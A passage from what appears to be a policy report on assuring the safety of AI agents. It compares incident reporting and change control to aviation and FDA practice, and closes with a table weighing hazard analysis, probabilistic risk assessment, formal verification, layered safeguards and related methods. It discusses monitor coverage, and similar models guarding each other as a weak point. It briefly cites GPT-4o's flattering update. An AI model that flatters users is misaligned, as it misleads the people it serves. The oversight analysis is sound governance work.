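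Comparing companies' reported incident rates can mislead if their monitors catch different shares of incidents. Suppose two companies each run a million agent tasks. The first reports 40 incidents and its monitors catch 80% of all incidents, so the true number is about 50. The second reports 10, but its monitors catch only 10%, so the true number is about 100. The second company's reported rate is a quarter of the first's, even though its true rate is about twice as high. Aviation's confidential reports have a similar weakness, and NASA warns against calculating rates from them. Aircraft crash rates are instead calculated from accidents, which are hard to hide, and published flight hours.

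Carlucci and colleagues suggest that developers regularly disclose how much of their agents' activity they monitor, how long staff take to respond to alerts, and how many exceptions to the rules they have granted. Developers would publish totals and give an auditor the details in confidence. Combined with the number of tasks, these figures would make incident counts much easier to interpret.

Change control, like incident reporting, is meant to keep the evidence up to date. An aircraft manufacturer needs the regulator's approval for a major design change, so the aircraft in service matches the one that engineers assessed. Under SB 53, a developer must publish a new report when it releases a substantially modified frontier model. The EU Code requires developers to update their risk assessment when a change undermines it. But neither makes the developer wait for a regulator's approval or has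 an equivalent of the FDA's change control plans, in which the regulator agrees in advance to the tests for future versions.

The larger difficulty, which Lee and colleagues raised, is that a supplier may update a model without notice. A hospital or bank can reduce this problem by insisting on a fixed version and repeating its own tests before accepting a new one. It should also retest its monitors, which were tuned to the old model. For the developer of an open chat service, the most useful part of change control is the ability to reverse a change quickly, as OpenAI did with the flattering update to GPT-4o. The developer still needs a way to notice the harm before it can reverse the change.

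| Method | Main assumption | Fit with general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis with STPA | Analysts can identify who controls what, and through which feedback | Good for agents inside an organisation; weaker for open chat services; gives no probabilities |
| Probabilistic risk assessment | Analysts know the paths to harm and can estimate each step | Useful for comparing safeguards; totals are too uncertain to show that a risk is below a strict limit |
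| Formal verification | Engineers can state the required behaviour precisely, and the system is small enough to check | Good for permission checks and narrow tools; poor for the model itself |
| Independent layers | The layers fail for different reasons | Good if testers measure the overlap; misleading if similar models guard each other |
| Incident reporting | People detect and report incidents, and exposure is known | Good for finding new hazards; public data can't yet give a rate |
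| Change control | The system in service is the one that engineers assessed | Workable with fixed versions and repeated tests; weak when a supplier changes the model without notice |
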